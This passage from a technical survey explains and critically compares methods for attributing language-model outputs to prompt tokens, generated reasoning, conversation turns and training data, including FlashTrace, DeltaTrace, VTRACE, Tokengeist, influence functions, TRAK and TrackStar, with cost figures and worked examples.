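Averaged graphs can still be very large. For one 14-turn conversation in which the model's answers ended in repetitive nonsense, Der and colleagues' graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million connections. Automatic pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 connections, from which they built a readable version by hand. This version linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to bypass safety rules. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on many human choices in selecting and grouping the nodes.

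They also tested whether the graphs show which part of a prompt is relevant. They wrote 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each meant to trigger one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was higher for every question than for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For example, the paragraph about showing the steps in mathematics received 6.2% with the neutral question and 7.0% with a multiplication problem. Both figures are below the 8.3% that an equal split would give each paragraph, so a user who saw only the shares, without the neutral comparison, would probably overlook the right paragraph.

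To check the connections between features, Der and colleagues changed features inside the model 36,000 times and measured the effect on later features. The predicted direction was almost always right, and larger predicted effects generally went with larger measured ones. Agreement weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six, probably because longer texts allow more indirect effects that a gradient calculation leaves out. They didn't run these interventions on the documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the features there are descriptions that haven't been tested in this way.

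## Explaining long generated answers and reasoning

Most of the examples so far explain a single output, such as the probability of "30 June". A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives that date, and someone could want an explanation of any of them. Explaining long outputs takes more computation. It is also less clear which text an explanation should attribute the answer to, because the model bases its answer partly on text it wrote itself.

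### One explanation per token

The obvious way to explain a long answer is to explain each token separately and average the results, but the work then grows in proportion to the answer's length. Pan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours to explain one 5,000-token generation.

Much of that work is unnecessary if one set of scores for the whole answer is enough. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so Integrated Gradients can run once on the total. Masking methods still need only one pass per masked copy.

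The factor of M remains when each word needs its own explanation, as when a reader wants to know which clause of a contract led to each word of a summary. It also remains for methods whose scores aren't additive across answer tokens, such as Information Flow Routes (IFR) (Ferrando and Voita, 2024). IFR follows the vectors that tokens pass to one another inside the model and scores each by how much it contributes to the vector that receives it.

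### How reasoning absorbs the scores

In the lease example, sentence 3 ties the end date to a building permit and sentence 17 gives the permit's expiry date. Suppose the model first writes "The lease ends when the permit expires, and the permit expires on 30 June", and then answers "30 June". If someone hides sentence 17 but leaves the written reasoning in place, the answer's probability hardly changes, because the date still appears in the reasoning. The same problem arises when a document states a fact twice.

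Pan and colleagues illustrate this by giving Qwen3 8B, a fairly small language model, a variable-tracking problem from RULER. When the model answered directly, the highest-scoring 10% of input tokens included 26% of the key ones. When it reasoned first, they included only 9%, about what a random ranking would include. The input's share of the total score fell from 19% to 7%, and the rest went to text the model wrote.

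These figures come from one example, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it usually is. The paper is also inconsistent about which method produced them. Its main text names AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers, but an appendix says the recovery figures come from a masking method.

Low scores for the input can be correct, because with the reasoning held fixed, the answer depends mostly on the last few lines of that reasoning. But someone checking the answer against the lease wants to know where those lines came from, and a method that stops at the reasoning can't show that.

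Some of the reasoning also has very little influence on the answer. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) split a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and used Integrated Gradients to score each segment's influence on the answer. About 30% to 40% of the segments held 80% of the total score. As a check, they had the model answer 32 times before and after adding each segment. High-scoring segments whose tokens had a mix of positive and negative scores raised the share of correct answers the most.

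A method that traces evidence through the reasoning could perhaps skip all but the important segments. The saving would be modest because the important segments tend to be longer. With a slightly stricter cutoff, they made up a third of the segments but contained 45% of the tokens.

### Adding up the targets first

FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, changes IFR so that it can explain a whole span of text at once. In an attention step, source token j sends a vector v_j to target token i, scaled by the attention weight α_ij. The vector doesn't depend on which token receives it, so for a target span S

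$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j = v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

Computing the left side means processing a long vector once for every target token, while the right side only requires adding up ordinary numbers and then processing the vector once. For M target tokens, N source tokens and vectors with D entries, this reduces the work from about M × N × D operations to N × (M + D). With 5,000 target tokens and 4,096 entries per vector, this step takes about 2,250 times fewer operations.

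FlashTrace also adds up the vectors of the target tokens. If Y is that sum and Z is everything one source token contributes to it, the source token scores

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert Y\rVert_1 - \lVert Y-Z\rVert_1\bigr)$$

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is the amount by which the target would shrink without that contribution. FlashTrace repeats the calculation in every layer, rescales the scores and adds them up.

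For a 5,000-token target, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR took over 38 minutes, which Pan and colleagues report as a speed-up of more than 130 times. The input in that test was only 100 tokens long, so the figure applies to long answers, not long documents. On HotpotQA questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP only 2.6. FlashTrace lost most of its speed advantage over IFR here, and the final answers to these questions are probably short, which leaves little time to save. It still had the best RISE deletion score (0.025, compared with 0.040 for IFR and 0.232 for AttnLRP).

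FlashTrace needs the attention weights from every layer but, like AT2, can recompute them instead of storing them all. For a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, recomputing them cut peak memory from 35 to 13 gigabytes but took 42% longer.

Adding up the targets before scoring can also lose evidence. Suppose a source token adds 2 to the same entry in two answer tokens, and the entry's final value is 3 in the first and −3 in the second. If each answer token is explained separately, the source token scores 2 for the first and 0 for the second. When FlashTrace adds the targets together, they cancel to 0, so the source token scores 0. Real vectors have thousands of entries and rarely cancel completely. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say it did not harm their results.

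They describe two other failures. When many tokens each supply a little of the evidence, the scores spread thinly and key tokens can drop out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can also get scores that are too high.

### Following the reasoning back

To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. The first pass explains the final answer. The next pass explains the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by its score from the first pass. If w⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of input scores from pass k, and ρ_k is the share of that pass's total score that went to the reasoning, the final input scores are

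$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\,w^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\,w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Suppose the first pass on the lease gives 0.90 to the reasoning, 0.08 to sentence 17 and 0.02 to sentence 3. The second pass gives 0.60 to the reasoning and 0.20 to each of the two sentences. With one hop, sentence 17 scores 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26 and sentence 3 scores 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.20. Sentence 3's score rises from a quarter of sentence 17's to about three quarters.

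Hops made almost no difference when Pan and colleagues tested them on MoreHopQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning.

| Hops | RISE (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

These numbers do not support Pan and colleagues' claim that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness. The deletion test ranks only the input tokens, so their share of the score doesn't matter, and hops can improve RISE only by changing the order of these tokens. In the lease example, sentence 17 ranks above sentence 3 with or without a hop.

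Other methods trace reasoning in smaller pieces. CAGE (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) works backwards through the reasoning one sentence at a time. Pan and colleagues consider it too slow for long contexts. To compare FlashTrace with a similar but finer method, they built a tracer that runs IFR separately on every reasoning token. On MoreHopQA, this tracer took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace, and had a slightly better RISE score (0.116 against 0.128). FlashTrace is therefore a reasonable approximation of the slower tracer. The slower tracer took only seconds in this test, although Pan and colleagues mention "hours" in their summary of the comparison.

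The choice of target matters much more than the number of hops. On HotpotQA, explaining only the last token of the response instead of the full span cut recall of the evidence from 38% to 16% and worsened the RISE score from 0.033 to 0.214. On 133 programming exercises, FlashTrace explained all the generated code and scored 0.013, while IFR explained only the last line and scored 0.710.

FlashTrace's largest lead over older methods was on variable tracking, but it disappeared in a later test. With two hops and three parallel chains, Pan and colleagues reported recall of 70% for FlashTrace, 14% for IFR and 21% for AttnLRP. Liang and colleagues later tested the same task with the same 10% budget and found 72% for FlashTrace, 81% for IFR and 83% for AttnLRP. They ranked only tokens from the passage, not the question or instructions, which probably explains most of the change. If so, IFR and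 AttnLRP had found the right part of the passage in the first test too, but had ranked parts of the question or instructions above it. The reasoning may disturb the ranking of the evidence less than the one-example demonstration suggests.

### Two runs and a secant

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues developed, runs the model once on the real prompt and once on a copy in which end markers replace all the tokens to be explained. The response stays the same in both runs. DeltaTrace then divides the difference in the response's log-probability, ΔF, among the input tokens.

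It does so in one backward pass, but it replaces each derivative with a secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input between the two runs. For example, a number x might be 0 in the masked run and 2 in the real one. The model squares x to get h, and the output F is the smaller of h and 1.

| | Masked run | Real run | Secant slope | Derivative at the real input |
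|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | | |
| h = x² | 0 | 4 | 4 / 2 = 2 | 4 |
| F = min(h, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the secant slopes gives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The input changed by 2, so its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the change in F. The ordinary gradient is 4 × 0 = 0 because F has reached its limit, so a gradient method would give x a score of 0.

When an operation multiplies two changing numbers, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 5, the product rises by 2.8. The value gets the average weight times its own change, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the weight gets the average value times its own change, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Every step preserves the total, so the token scores add up to ΔF. The scores can be positive or negative, and a user can sum them to score a sentence or passage.

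Scores that add up to the exact total can still be divided among the inputs in different ways. For example, when a changes from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 2, (a + b)³ rises from 0 to 27. If a network adds first and then cubes, DeltaTrace gives 9 to a and 18 to b. If the network multiplies out the brackets and adds up the terms, a gets 10 and b gets 17. DeltaTrace's scores therefore depend partly on how a network does its calculation, even when the function is the same. Shapley values depend only on the outputs, so they would be the same for both networks.

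DeltaTrace deals with absorption by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose masking the lease lowers the log-probability of the written reasoning by 6 but that of the final "30 June" by only 0.1, because the date still appears in the reasoning. With the whole response as the target, DeltaTrace divides 6.1 among the lease's tokens and needs no hops. However, the scores then explain the whole response, not the answer specifically. In a response of 2,000 tokens, the date may account for very little of the total, and text that shaped the style or length of the reasoning can score higher than the clause that determined the answer.

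The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 gigabytes of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used at most 21.5 gigabytes. The method's extra memory grows in proportion to the text's length because it handles attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights.

### Seven methods, two verdicts

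Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released. The examples come from ten RULER tasks, HotpotQA, MoreHopQA and a set of competition mathematics problems. On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS on 11. Its largest gain over FlashTrace was on mathematics, where it lowered RISE from FlashTrace's 0.349 to 0.232.

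A test on 48 HotpotQA questions measured how often each method's top-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact. AttnLRP's did for 42 questions, DeltaTrace's and IFR's for 41 each, and FlashTrace's for 36. A newer method is therefore not always better at finding evidence, though a difference of one question means little.

The planted-sentence tasks are more informative because the two kinds of test give conflicting results. Each task requires retrieving either several codes stored under different keys or several values stored under one key.

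| Task | Recall at 10%, FlashTrace | Recall at 10%, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 46% | 67% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 4 keys | 40% | 47% | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| 8 keys | 8% | 14% | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| 2 values | 53% | 78% | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| 4 values | 49% | 57% | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| 8 values | 20% | 25% | 0.183 | 0.116 |

With several keys, DeltaTrace found more of the planted evidence, but FlashTrace had better deletion scores. The same happened on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B.

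The budget probably lowers the eight-key recall scores somewhat, but it can't explain most of the fall from 67% to 14%. The inputs are about 1,024 tokens long, so the top 10% is about 102 tokens. Neither paper gives the length of the planted evidence. If each of the eight sentences takes 20 tokens, they total 160 and the highest possible recall is 64%. At 30 tokens each, it is 43%. For the maximum to be as low as 14%, the evidence would have to fill about three-quarters of the text.

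A random ranking would have a recall of about 10%, so DeltaTrace was barely above chance and FlashTrace was below it. IFR and the masking methods had a recall of only about 1%. Scores that far below chance suggest that these methods consistently ranked other tokens highest.

Those tokens may well be in the question. Recall was higher for the eight-value question, which names only one key, than for the eight-key question, which has to name eight, even though both have the same number of planted values. This would also explain why the tests disagree. If someone masks the keys in the question, the model can't identify which codes to return, and the response quickly becomes unlikely. A ranking that puts the question first would then do well on deletion, but recall would count those tokens as misses. Neither paper tests this directly, but a tester could do so by ranking the passage and the question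 separately.

Liang and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, tested their own method, and both teams' main RULER results come from short inputs. FlashTrace still did well in Pan and colleagues' longest faithfulness test, but that test used only 4,096 tokens, far fewer than a 100,000-token document.

### Every path at once

Models that read images often describe the image before they answer, so evidence in the image can reach the answer through many words. *Tracing the Evidence* gives the example of a question about a picture of an officer, where the officer's cap influences the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Scoring only the direct effect of each image patch on the answer ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

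Their method, VTRACE, finds that total without listing the paths. It first builds a table W of direct scores between every pair of tokens. In the table W², each entry adds up the paths with one stop on the way, W³ covers paths with two stops, and so on. Tokens can influence only later tokens, so no path can loop and the sum has a simple exact form:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2W^2 + \gamma^3W^3 + \dots = (I-\gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

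I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight given to longer paths. Suppose γ is 1 and a patch has a direct score of 0.10 for the answer. The patch also reaches the answer through one word, with scores of 0.4 and 0.5, and through another, with scores of 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying the scores along each path and adding the results gives 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.45, while the strongest path alone gives 0.20.

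VTRACE then corrects the balance between image and text, because other methods tend to score answer options and punctuation higher than the relevant part of the picture. It masks the whole image, then all the prompt text, then both, and uses the results to compute one Shapley value for the image and one for the text. For example, if the three maskings lower the response's log-probability by 2, 5 and 6 respectively, the image gets ½(2 + 6 − 5) = 1.5 and the text gets 4.5. VTRACE would then rescale the image scores to make up a quarter of the total.

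On six sets of visual reasoning problems, VTRACE's RISE deletion score for image and text together (lower is better) averaged about 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the next-best method on each set. The seven competing methods included FlashTrace. Removing path tracing lowered VTRACE's insertion score (higher is better) from 0.61 to 0.47, while removing the correction between image and text lowered it only to 0.60.

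On MoreHopQA, by contrast, hops made no difference to FlashTrace's results. The two methods start from different direct scores and were tested on different kinds of model, so path tracing may help mainly when the direct scores alone are unreliable.

VTRACE is also fast, because it uses the same table to explain every part of the response. Explaining one span took 0.24 seconds, and explaining all the generated tokens took 0.26. At around 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP. But the table has an entry for every pair of tokens, so at 100,000 tokens it would have 10 billion entries and take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, not counting the model itself. The paper leaves long documents and inputs with several images to later work.

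### Conversations with tools

An AI agent, a model that calls tools such as a booking system, may produce dozens of messages before it makes the claim that someone wants to check. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer in turn 28, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An ordinary explanation gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim rests on turn 24, where the assistant decided that the customer was eligible based on a health reason from turn 23 and a booking record from turn 9.

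Tokengeist finds such chains by explaining one turn at a time:

1. Score all earlier turns for their effect on the claim, using any existing attribution method, and keep up to three.
2. If a kept turn comes from the user or the system instructions, stop there.
3. If it is a tool's result, go to the assistant message that called the tool.
4. Explain each assistant message in the same way, to a depth of at most eight steps.

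Tang and colleagues collected 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, used some to choose Tokengeist's settings, and reported results on the other 3,592. In the harder of their two collections, which averages 27 turns per conversation, the two strongest attention-based methods found 18% of the original sources without Tokengeist and 87% with it. The F1 score for finding the right turns also rose, for example from 24% to 68% for average attention on Llama 3.1 8B, so the improvement did not come simply from returning more turns.

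Much of the gain doesn't depend on the model's internals. When Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a simple measure of similarity in meaning, recall of the original sources still rose from 40% to 77%. Following tool results back to their calls, without further tracing, added at most 4 points. The main benefit comes from breaking one long search into several short ones. Similarity was much worse than attention at recovering the links between turns, so attention still helps identify the intermediate steps.

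These results are better evidence of where information came from than of what the model used. Language models produced the reference chains, and people checked only a small part of them. The agent in the harder collection was GPT-4.1, whose internals are private, so Llama and other open models supplied the attention weights. Tang and colleagues also had two of the open models rewrite the assistant's messages so that each could explain its own text. For Llama, recall rose from 31% to 89%, so the gain doesn't depend on using a different model. That test covered only 398 statements, because the researchers had to leave out every conversation where the rewriting broke the chain.

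Tokengeist records the turns it has visited and doesn't explain them again, so it never needs more explanations than the conversation has turns. Without this record, following three branches at each of eight steps could take 3⁸ = 6,561 explanations. With average attention, each explanation takes one forward pass. A 27-turn conversation therefore needs at most 27 passes, which is easily manageable, but tracing one claim through an agent's log with thousands of long turns could still take thousands.

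## Tracing an output to training data at scale

A language model asked to complete "Disneyland is named after" will probably write "Walt Disney". The model learned that name in training, so the explanation has to show which of the D training examples made the output likely. Scoring the prompt can't show this, because the prompt doesn't contain the name.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model by searching all 365 million passages of C4, the web text they had trained it on. The direct approach would be to leave out one passage, retrain the model, and measure how far the probability of an output such as "Walt Disney" falls. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The model went through C4's 160 billion tokens twice,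 so one training run took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. A graphics card doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than a year for one run, and about 440 million years to repeat it for every passage. Shapley values would take even longer because, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, they require a training run for each of the 2ᴰ possible subsets of D passages.

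### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without training again. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The derivation has three steps:

1. Training looks for parameters that minimise the average loss. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero.
2. Giving example z a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to that gradient, where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters must then shift by some amount Δθ to bring the total back to zero. Let H be the Hessian, a p × p table of second derivatives that describes how the average gradient changes as the parameters move. Then HΔθ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
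3. This shift changes the loss on the query q by about ∇L(q) · Δθ. Removing z from the training set is the same as setting ε to −1/D.

Together, these steps give

$$\text{change in } L(q) \text{ from removing } z \;\approx\; \frac{1}{D}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that removing z from the training data would make the query's output less likely. The Hessian represents how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. If the other examples tightly constrain a parameter, one example can hardly change it.

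For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same delivery time for every parcel, and its loss is half the squared error. Trained on deliveries of 2, 4, 6 and 12 days, it predicts the average, 6. For a parcel that took 1 day, the loss is ½(6 − 1)² = 12.5. Without the 12-day delivery, the model would predict 4 and the loss would be 4.5. In the formula, the query's gradient is 6 − 1 = 5, the training example's gradient is 6 − 12 = −6, and H is 1, so the estimated change in loss is ¼ × 5 × (−6) = −7.5. The actual change is −8. The estimate is slightly off because removing one of four examples is not a small change.

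The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Large language models meet neither condition. Their training usually stops early, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace H with G + λI. G approximates H without any downward curvature, and adding the small constant λ makes the matrix invertible. With this change, the score estimates the effect of reweighting an example while a penalty keeps the model close to its current weights and outputs, which can differ from the effect of retraining from scratch.

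### Two costs

Koh and Liang identify two computational problems. The first is that building and inverting H takes about Dp² + p³ operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up 256 exabytes (256 million terabytes) at four bytes each.

Koh and Liang approximate s = H⁻¹∇L(q) without building this table. They repeatedly multiply H by a list of numbers, and each of these steps takes about as long as one gradient calculation. The score of each training example is then s · ∇L(z)/D, so s is computed once per query instead of once per example. Computing s can still be slow. For a digit classifier with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang used 10 runs of 5,000 steps, nearly one step per image. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of steps.

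The second problem is computing a gradient for every training example. Each gradient is as large as the model, and *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) calls storing them impractical for models with billions of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one gradient takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a billion examples would take up 32 exabytes. Recomputing the gradients for each new query would avoid storing them, but one pass over C4 with Chang and colleagues' model takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. That is half as many as training took, because training went through every passage twice.

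Compression makes it feasible to store the gradients. A gradient compressed to 65,536 numbers takes up 0.26 megabytes, so a billion of them take up 262 terabytes. Most later methods reduce one of these two requirements, and they differ mainly in what they discard.

### Dropping the Hessian

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't use a Hessian. It starts from a single training step. If the model takes a step on example z with learning rate η, its parameters move by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on q by about η∇L(q) · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up this quantity over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

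$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L(q,\theta_c)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_c)$$

Here θ_c and η_c are the parameters and learning rate at checkpoint c. The method assumes that training used plain gradient steps and that a few checkpoints can represent the whole run. The only preparation is saving the checkpoints, but each checkpoint adds a gradient calculation for every training example.

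Without the Hessian, common patterns can dominate the scores. Suppose the gradient for the Disneyland query is (10, 1), where the first number concerns the sentence pattern "X is named after Y" and the second concerns Disneyland. A passage about the name of another town has gradient (10, 0), and a differently worded passage about Disneyland has gradient (0, 5). The dot products are 100 and 5, so the passage about the other town ranks first. But if the pattern is common in the training data, the curvature might be 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Dividing each direction's contribution by its curvature gives scores of 1 and 5, so the Disneyland passage ranks first. Real parameters don't separate this neatly, but the same problem occurs when thousands of web pages share a format.

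### Splitting the Hessian into small matrices

EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters, keeps an approximate Hessian. It relies on the structure of a layer's gradient. For one token, this gradient is the product of the layer's input a and the gradient at its output g, with one entry for each pair of numbers. EK-FAC assumes that a and g vary independently and that different layers don't interact. The curvature of a layer is then approximately

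$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

where A describes how the inputs vary together, S does the same for the output gradients, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. To invert the result, it is enough to invert A and S separately.

Storing A and S takes far less space than storing the Hessian itself. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and S together have 285 million. EK-FAC then improves the approximation by measuring how much the gradients vary along each of the 67 million directions that A and S define.

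A and S need fitting only once. For each query, EK-FAC multiplies the query's gradient by the approximate inverse, which is fast. *Usable XAI* (2024), which ran the method on models with up to 13 billion parameters, reused the product for all training examples. But EK-FAC still needs the gradient of every training example, and it normally recomputes these gradients for each new batch of queries. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one pass over the training data. According to Chang and colleagues, Grosse's group still searched only a small part of the pretraining corpus, for fewer than 100 queries.

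Analysing fewer layers reduces the work further. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), attention layers held a quarter of the analysed parameters but only 14.5% of the influence. Leaving them out cut the running time by about a quarter but lowered the quality of the estimates from 0.61 to 0.52.

### Shrinking the gradients

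TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) compresses each training gradient once, multiplying it by a table of random numbers to reduce it from p numbers to k, and stores the result. This works because random projection approximately preserves dot products. For two gradients of length 1, the error in their dot product is typically about 1/√k, or 0.004 for k = 65,536. TRAK then builds a k × k Hessian approximation from the compressed gradients. A new query requires one gradient, the same projection, and a dot product with each stored example.

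As with sampled Shapley values, the largest error grows with the number of candidates. Under the same assumption of independent, normally distributed noise, the largest error among a billion unrelated examples is about six times the typical error, or 0.023. An example whose true similarity to the query is 0.02 could therefore rank below an unrelated one. A larger k reduces the noise, but storage grows in proportion to k.

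TRAK also assumes that the model's output changes almost linearly with its parameters. To make this more plausible, it measures the output as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the output's probability, as ContextCite does. The size of the table of random numbers is another obstacle. For 8 billion parameters and k = 65,536, the table has 5.2 × 10¹⁴ entries, so even generating them as needed takes a lot of computation.

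LoGra (Choe and colleagues, 2024) replaces this table with two small ones per layer. It compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately and only then multiplies them:

$$P_{\text{out}}\Bigl(\sum_t g_t a_t^{\top}\Bigr)P_{\text{in}}^{\top} = \sum_t \bigl(P_{\text{out}}\,g_t\bigr)\bigl(P_{\text{in}}\,a_t\bigr)^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the tokens t in the example. The right side equals the left but doesn't require forming the full gradient. Compressing the 4,096 × 16,384 layer to 64 × 64 numbers this way takes 1.3 million random numbers, compared with 275 billion for ordinary projection. Chang and colleagues note that the original TracIn paper had already described an equivalent projection. LoGra normally also approximates the Hessian separately for each layer, assuming, as EK-FAC does, that layers don't interact.

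### An index of a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, combines several of these ideas. It gives each example the vector

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. V is an estimate of each parameter's typical squared gradient, which the training software already keeps. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. P is the two-sided projection to 65,536 numbers, and R is the Hessian approximation in the smaller space. Chang and colleagues build R mostly from the queries' own gradients, so that it reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the pattern "X is named after Y".

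Chang and colleagues computed the projected gradients of all 365 million C4 passages once and stored them in an 87-terabyte index. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536 numbers per passage, but there wasn't enough memory to use more. Each query requires computing one new gradient and comparing it with the whole index. Reading the index at 10 gigabytes per second takes about 2.4 hours, but thousands of queries can share one reading. The researchers used 5,415 factual queries.

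TrackStar uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients. If two passages have gradients that point in the same direction but one is twice as large, the influence formula gives that passage twice the effect, while TrackStar gives both the same score. This stops long, irrelevant passages from filling the top of the list, but the scores only rank passages and don't estimate how much the output would change if someone removed one.

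TrackStar also uses gradients only from the end of training. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn very common facts early, after which the passages it learned them from have small gradients. Using several checkpoints, as TracIn does, could capture some of this early learning but would take several times as much computation.

For the Disneyland query, TrackStar's top passage is about Gerlaw City, which was named after a settler called Robert Gerlaw. The passage may have helped by teaching the model that places are named after people, or R may not have reduced the weight of the sentence pattern enough. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

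### Storing less per example

A stored index makes new queries much faster, but reading it becomes the main delay. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that loading gradients took 96% of LoGra's query time on GPT-2, a small language model. *LoRIF* approximates each layer's compressed gradient, a table of numbers, as the product of one column and one row, so a 64 × 64 table needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096. It also keeps only the strongest directions of the Hessian approximation, so the full approximation never has to fit in memory. Both steps assume that a few directions contain most of the useful information.

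The GPT-2 comparison used 487 queries and about 233,000 training examples. It shows how differently the methods divide the work.

| Method | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.3 GB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, largest setting | 617 GB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium setting | 18 GB | 26 seconds |

The times for LoGra and LoRIF leave out the gradient pass that builds the index. EK-FAC is slow because it recomputes the training gradients. LoRIF's medium setting gives up some accuracy for its speed compared with the other two rows. However, Li and colleagues found that keeping one column and one row of a larger table was usually a better trade-off than keeping a more exact copy of a smaller one.

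*Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces safety problems to training data, uses the same format to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

A few queries may not need an index. The Bergson software can stream the training data past a fixed set of queries, keep the scores and discard the gradients. This takes almost no storage and doesn't require compression, but every new set of queries needs another pass through the data. Quirke and colleagues recommend a stored index for many queries, and methods that follow the training process itself, such as MAGIC, for the most precise work. These methods need a new training run or saved checkpoints.

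### The largest runs so far

The table gives the largest run of each method in the works discussed here. Some of these runs come from later comparisons by other researchers.

| Method | Computed once | Computed for new queries | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | saved checkpoints | query and training gradients at each checkpoint | 1.38 billion parameters, 18.2 billion tokens |
| EK-FAC | A and S for each layer | query gradients and a pass over the training data | 52 billion parameters, part of the pretraining corpus |
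| TRAK | compressed training gradients and Hessian | query gradients and dot products | 8 billion parameters, 19.6 million sentences |
| LoGra | same, with two-sided projection | same | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples |
| TrackStar | same, with extra corrections | same | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens |
| LoRIF | one column and row per layer, main Hessian directions | same | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples |

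The TracIn figure comes from *STRIDE* (2026), which estimates influence from the effects of changing whole subsets of the data. Its method was also used at the scale of 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion tokens. *STRIDE* reports that LoGra could not feasibly finish at that size, and estimates LoGra's running time from the first few thousand examples. Chang and colleagues had already used a projection equivalent to LoGra's on a larger model and nearly nine times as many tokens, so the limit was probably the computing budget.

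On Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, LoRIF needed 358 gigabytes of storage for 3.8 million examples and took 222 seconds to process 1,000 queries, compared with 1,949 gigabytes and 1,088 seconds for LoGra. At that rate, LoRIF would need about 94 terabytes for a billion examples. Li and colleagues say this makes gradient-based attribution "practical at frontier scale". That is true of storage and query time, but their examples came from fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model how to respond. They also shortened the texts to save computation, and they leave full pretraining corpora to future work.

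The largest model is in *dattri-LLM*, where Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC and two other methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end graphics cards. Each run of this speed test covered about 262,000 tokens (512 sequences of 512 tokens), roughly 600,000 times fewer than TrackStar searched. The test shows that the calculation fits on the hardware, but not that anyone has searched a pretraining corpus with a model of that size.

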